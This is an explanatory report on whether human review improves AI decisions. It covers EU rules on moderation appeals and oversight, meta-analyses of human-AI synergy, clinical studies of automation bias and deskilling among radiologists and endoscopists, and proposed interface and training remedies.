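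The Hansons were running their business from Portugal. If a program rejected their appeal without human supervision, the rejection appears to conflict with Article 20. Article 21 also allowed them to take the dispute to a certified body outside Meta. Meta's statement that they couldn't request another review could apply only to its own process.

The Act doesn't specify how closely a person must look at each complaint. An employee who reads the post and the user's explanation may catch mistakes that a second automated decision would miss, but one who approves hundreds of proposed rejections at a time might let nearly all of them through. Both would satisfy a rule that requires only some human supervision, so regulators would need to examine how reviewers work and how often they change a decision.

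Article 15 requires platforms to publish indicators of their automated moderation's accuracy and possible error rate. Article 42 requires the largest platforms to break these indicators down by official EU language and to give details of the staff who moderate in each one. The breakdown could be used to test part of the employees' claim that AI performs worse outside English, but it leaves out languages such as Amharic that are not official in the EU.

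Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) covers January to June 2025, so its figures can't measure the systems Meta announced in March 2026. Later reports can, but each platform calculates its own error rate. A platform that bases the rate on reversed decisions will make its systems look more accurate if it discourages appeals or rejects them automatically. Experts could estimate the error rate better by judging a random sample of decisions, including decisions to leave posts online, without seeing the AI's answer.

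Outside dispute bodies avoid one of these problems, because the platform doesn't judge its own decision. But their cases are even less typical than ordinary appeals, since they usually come from people who disputed a decision, failed to get it changed and pursued it further. If such a body reversed 60% of the decisions it examined, that would be good evidence that the platform's own appeals process misses mistakes, but it would not mean that the platform gets 60% of its decisions wrong.

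## When does human review make the result worse?

Suppose an AI gives the right answer on 90 of 100 cases, and a reviewer who checks them all corrects 5 of the 10 errors but also overturns 10 of the 90 right answers. That leaves 85 right answers (90 + 5 − 10), so her review has made the result worse, even though she caught half of the errors and kept 89% of the right answers.

Review improves on the AI only if it repairs more answers than it breaks. If the AI's accuracy is *a*, and the reviewer corrects a share *r* of its errors and overturns a share *b* of its right answers, that means

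(1 − *a*) × *r* > *a* × *b*.

When the AI is 90% accurate, human review improves the result only if the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer corrects is more than 9 times the share of its right answers that the reviewer overturns. When the AI is 98% accurate, it has to be more than 49 times. A reviewer who corrects half of the errors can therefore overturn up to about 5.6% of the right answers in the first case before making the result worse, but only about 1% in the second, so the same reviewer can improve the less accurate system and harm the more accurate one.

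### Two meta-analyses

The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues and their automated successor to it, *AutoAnalysis*, measure results with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores vary). If people's accuracy on a task has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a *g* of −0.23 is a loss of 2.3 points.

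| | 2024 review | *AutoAnalysis*, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Human with AI, compared with the human alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Human with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Results behind the last comparison | 370 | 171 |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. In both analyses, people working with AI did better on average than people alone (augmentation), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (the opposite of synergy). Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, caution that the 2024 figures come from experiments mostly done before today's language models, often with simple classifiers. The newer analysis, which covers almost entirely different studies, found the same pattern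 with generative AI.

The 2024 averages include two opposite results. The combination of people and AI beat both when people alone did better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better of the two (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The arithmetic above may also contribute, because a more accurate AI leaves reviewers fewer errors to correct and more right answers that they could wrongly change.

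The type of task also mattered. Human-AI combinations showed a loss when people chose between fixed options (−0.27), as reviewers usually do. The gain when people created something, such as a text or an image (0.19), was not statistically significant.

Results varied widely between experiments. For synergy, *I*², an estimate of the share of variation due to real differences between experiments rather than chance, was 97.7% in the 2024 review and 93.8% in *AutoAnalysis*. So a hospital can't assume that its own result will be close to either average.

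*AutoAnalysis* also has weaknesses. It relied on AI agents to search for papers, choose which to include and extract the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each step, and a different AI model checked another 30. That model found no errors in the extracted numbers, but even if it missed none, 30 papers is too small a sample to rule out errors in about 10% of papers. The 171 results on synergy also come from only 54 experiments. Leaving out the eight most unusual experiments shrinks the loss from 0.35 to 0.20, though it remains statistically significant.

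People and AI together did better in both respects when they divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task. Similarly, in the 2024 review, the three experiments that assigned parts of the task in advance had an average synergy of 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87. Dividing the work may not have caused the improvement in either case, because the experiments differed in other ways.

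Both meta-analyses average over all the cases in an experiment, so neither can show what happens on ambiguous ones. Suppose an AI is right on 76 of 80 clear cases and 12 of 20 ambiguous ones. After a reviewer checks all 100, 71 of the clear cases and 16 of the ambiguous ones are right. The total falls from 88 to 87, but it would have risen to 92 if she had reviewed only the ambiguous cases. Review could also help on clear cases and hurt on ambiguous ones. On the low-confidence questions that Xu and colleagues tested, people did no better than the model.

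### Which changes go wrong

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a condition for synergy on yes-or-no questions. They assume that when the reviewer and the AI agree, the final answer is the one they share. The combination then beats both of them if two things are true:

- When the final answer sides with the person against the AI, the person is right more than half the time.
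- When it sides with the AI against the person, the AI is right more than half the time.

The reviewer in the opening example overrode the AI 15 times and was right 5 times, so she fails the first test.

Campagner and colleagues then examined seven clinical studies. In each, doctors gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and then gave a final one. The studies of spinal X-rays and bowel growths used a real AI, and the other five simulated one. The last two columns are sums of the published counts.

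| Task | Doctors' first answer | AI alone | Final answer | AI errors corrected | Right AI answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 203 | 249 |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 72 | 102 |
| Bleeding risk on endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 414 | 702 |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 339 | 360 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 55 | 25 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 546 | 360 |
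| Bowel growths | 77% | 73% | 80% | 1,199 | 424 |

Synergy appeared in the last three studies, where the doctors were more accurate than the AI to begin with. In the first four, the AI was more accurate, and the doctors would have done better to accept all its answers. The 2024 meta-analysis found the same split, although these seven studies are too few to establish a rule.

In the first four studies, doctors lost accuracy mainly because they trusted the AI too little. The researchers instead call these results a "dominance trap" and suggest that people who rely on a strong AI stop correcting it. But in the knee study, doctors kept their own wrong answer 238 times when the AI was right, and gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one only 21 times. The other three studies show the same imbalance.

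*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, calls the tendency to reject useful AI advice "algorithmic aversion". It also warns of automation bias. A remedy for one can make the other worse.

### Accepting wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured automation bias by deliberately giving radiologists some wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

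| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If these rates applied to the last 40 mammograms, inexperienced radiologists would have rated about 62% of them correctly and very experienced ones about 71%. Accepting every suggestion without looking at the images would have given the correct rating for 70%. The inexperienced radiologists misrated four-fifths of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion and a fifth of those with a right one.

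The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead even experts, but not how often this happens in a clinic. The researchers taught the radiologists to trust the system, then made it wrong on 30% of the later mammograms. The table compares wrong advice with right advice, which probably raised the scores in the first column. Wrong advice may have done less harm when compared with no advice.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment that did include readings without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans. Where the AI had marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed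 at 19. Thirty readings per group are too few to show that experts are unaffected by the AI's mistakes, and the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study were affected.

Reviewers may be most prone to automation bias on difficult cases. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites a study in which an AI assistant improved pathologists' work overall but led them to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases. A reviewer who finds a slide hard to read has less evidence of her own to weigh against the AI's answer, so the AI can improve her results on average but make them worse on ambiguous cases.

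An AI can also make reviewers more confident without making them look again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they had revised their assessments after seeing an AI's output. When they changed a rating, they sometimes said the AI had drawn their attention to something they had missed. The main reason they gave for changing only their confidence was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement.

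### Counting the same evidence twice

A second opinion is worth less when it rests on the same evidence as the first. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment failed to allow for this.

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease before she looks at an X-ray. The X-ray makes the disease four times as likely to be present as absent, so she raises her estimate to 80%. An AI reads the same X-ray and also gives 80%. If its answer is based only on what she already saw, she should stay at 80%. If she instead treats it as new evidence, she multiplies the odds (4 × 4 = 16 to 1) and raises her estimate to 94%. If she operates when the probability reaches 90%, she would now operate, although she has learned nothing new about the patient.

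Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out when this mistake makes advice harmful. In their model, the benefit of showing someone an AI's advice is the value of what it adds to her own information, minus the cost of the way she misuses it. The result depends on overlap, the share of the AI's information that she already has:

- With low overlap, advice helps her even if she makes the mistake. As the AI improves, it eventually does better alone.
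- With intermediate overlap, a weak AI makes her worse, so a designer should withhold its advice. A stronger AI helps her, and a still stronger one does better alone.
- With high overlap, showing her the advice is never the best arrangement. Either she should decide alone or the AI should.

This is a theory, and its prediction that the AI always does better in the end assumes that people never learn to allow for the overlap between their information and the AI's. It does explain how accurate advice can reduce accuracy, and it supports giving reviewers information that the AI lacks, such as a patient's history or the rest of a conversation, to reduce the overlap.

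People and AI also tend to fail on the same cases, which limits how many of the AI's errors a reviewer can catch. In the study of bowel growths in the table above, the doctors' first answers were wrong on 48% of the videos that the AI misjudged and 14% of those it got right. Their overall error rate was 23%, so a hospital that knew only that figure would expect them to catch far more of the AI's errors than they did. The link was much weaker in the knee study, where doctors were wrong on 27% of the cases the AI misjudged and 23% of those it got right, so a hospital needs to measure the link for its own doctors and software.

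### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer who relies on an AI for months may become worse at the task without it, and then less able to notice the AI's mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use software that marks suspected growths on the screen.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland before and after their clinics introduced AI software for colonoscopy. In colonoscopies done without the software, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

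The study was observational, so something other than lost skill may explain the fall. Margondai and colleagues summarise the published objections. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas doctors find. The study covered only 19 doctors and didn't report how long they spent inspecting the bowel. The number of adenomas found per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

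A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who used AI in colonoscopies. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 doctors who carried out 5,013 examinations in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

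| Doctors | Before | With the software | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped inexperienced doctors while they used it. Once they stopped, neither they nor the experienced doctors performed significantly differently from before, after adjustment for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a growth were 0.93 times their earlier odds (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The fall in Poland corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73, just below that range.

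Both studies may be right, because they tested different situations. The Polish doctors were still using the software in other examinations, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary.

Their trial has limits too. Some inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14. Doctors also estimated the size of growths by eye. They may have improved with practice over the roughly two years the phases lasted, which could hide a loss.

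Early training with the software might even help. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025) that doctors who had trained with it got better results later, but they studied only six doctors.

Some losses of skill may not matter. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that doctors trained in keyhole surgery wouldn't know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Later techniques let them handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen. This example applies less to a reviewer whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes, because she needs the skill for as long as the AI makes them.

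### Tests of remedies

Having reviewers form an opinion before they see the AI's, as is often proposed, keeps their first judgement independent but doesn't ensure that they use the advice well. Doctors answered first in all seven studies in Campagner and colleagues' analysis, and in four of them they stuck to wrong answers often enough to do worse than the AI. In the trial of a custom GPT-4 tool described earlier, doctors scored higher on the final diagnosis and next steps when the AI gave its opinion first.

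Whether reviewers should judge a case before seeing the AI's answer may depend on which of the two is more accurate. Reviewers who form an opinion first are less likely to abandon a right answer because of bad advice, which matters most when they are more accurate than the AI. They are also less likely to accept good advice when their first opinion is wrong. The safety net in the German mammography study was a compromise, because it alerted radiologists after they had made their own judgement.

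Training is another remedy, and feedback seems to be the important part of it. Only 10 of the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis included experiments that told participants whether their answers were right. When *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed these papers, the value of an AI's explanations appeared to depend on feedback. Synergy averaged 0.30 (95% credible interval −0.18 to 0.48) when participants got both explanations and feedback, and −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) when they got explanations alone. People may find an explanation convincing even when it is unsound, and feedback lets them discover this.

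Other differences between the experiments could also explain the gap. Feedback is hardest to provide on the cases where reviewers most need it. A radiologist who clears a mammogram may learn of a missed cancer two years later, if at all, and a moderator who rules on a borderline joke never gets a definitive answer. A hospital could train radiologists on old cases with known outcomes, including some that the AI got wrong. Dratsch's radiologists had the opposite preparation, since they learned from the first ten suggestions they saw that the system was always right.

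Designers can also choose when to show the AI's answer. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Bondi and colleagues, which found that telling people an AI had deferred a case to them, without showing its prediction, could improve their performance. The AI's answer is least reliable on such cases, so hiding it keeps it from misleading people, and knowing that the AI deferred prompts them to take care.

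Gao and colleagues' method learns from past interactions how people respond to different displays. For each case, it then determines whether to ask a person, what to show them and how to combine their answer with the AI's. It matched or beat the alternatives in three tests, but one of these used simulated people.

In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) propose switching between two models. One is trained to agree with people on cases where they feel confident, and the other to be accurate on cases where they feel unsure. The proposal assumes that the more an AI agrees with people when they feel confident, the more they accept its advice when they feel unsure. Under this assumption, if an AI contradicts someone on 30% of the cases she feels sure of, she will accept its advice on only 70% of the others.

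In a test on images, switching raised the accuracy of the human–AI team by up to 9% over a standard model. Nobody used the system, though. The researchers calculated the gain from recorded data on people's accuracy and confidence, and assumed how people would respond to the advice. The system would also agree with people who are confident and wrong, so it could never alert a radiologist to a cancer she was sure wasn't there. The researchers counted no loss from this because they assumed that confident people ignore advice anyway. In the German study, however, radiologists changed their assessment after more than 1,000 alerts about scans they had judged unsuspicious.

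### A legal duty to oversee

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by understanding their limits, interpreting and overriding their output, and stopping them. The design must also enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely on the system too much, a tendency the article calls automation bias.

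The duty does not yet apply. It was due to take effect in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amending law postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Act does not list ordinary content moderation as a high-risk use, so the rules on complaints described in the previous section matter more for it.

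Knowing about automation bias may not prevent it. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites an experiment with chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after being warned that the system was unreliable. A provider could meet the wording of Article 14 by putting a warning on the screen and still leave reviewers as easy to mislead as before.

Critics object to the requirement for human review itself. Wilson and colleagues draw on a 2022 paper by Ben Green, who argues that oversight policies assume, without evidence, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. In his view, the policies let an agency adopt a flawed algorithm, put a person in charge of checking it and avoid responsibility for the harm. A reviewer who had 12 seconds for each case, couldn't open the patient's record and had to justify every override to a manager would miss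 most errors, but her name would still be on the decisions.

People can defend requirements for human review without claiming that it improves accuracy. Someone who loses a benefit or receives a wrong diagnosis may want a person who can explain the decision, reconsider it and take responsibility for it, even if a program would make slightly fewer mistakes. Neumann and colleagues make a similar argument about content moderators.

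This defence is weakest where the reviewer has no real power, because she can't answer for a decision she couldn't change. Article 26 of the Act partly addresses this by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Regulators could check whether organisations comply by asking how often reviewers override the system and how often the overrides are right.

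Accountability can still reduce accuracy. In the opening example it led to five extra errors per 100 cases, which a patient might or might not accept in exchange for having a doctor accountable. A hospital could reduce the number of extra errors by naming a doctor who answers for the AI's results, investigates complaints and can suspend the system, but doesn't reconsider every case.
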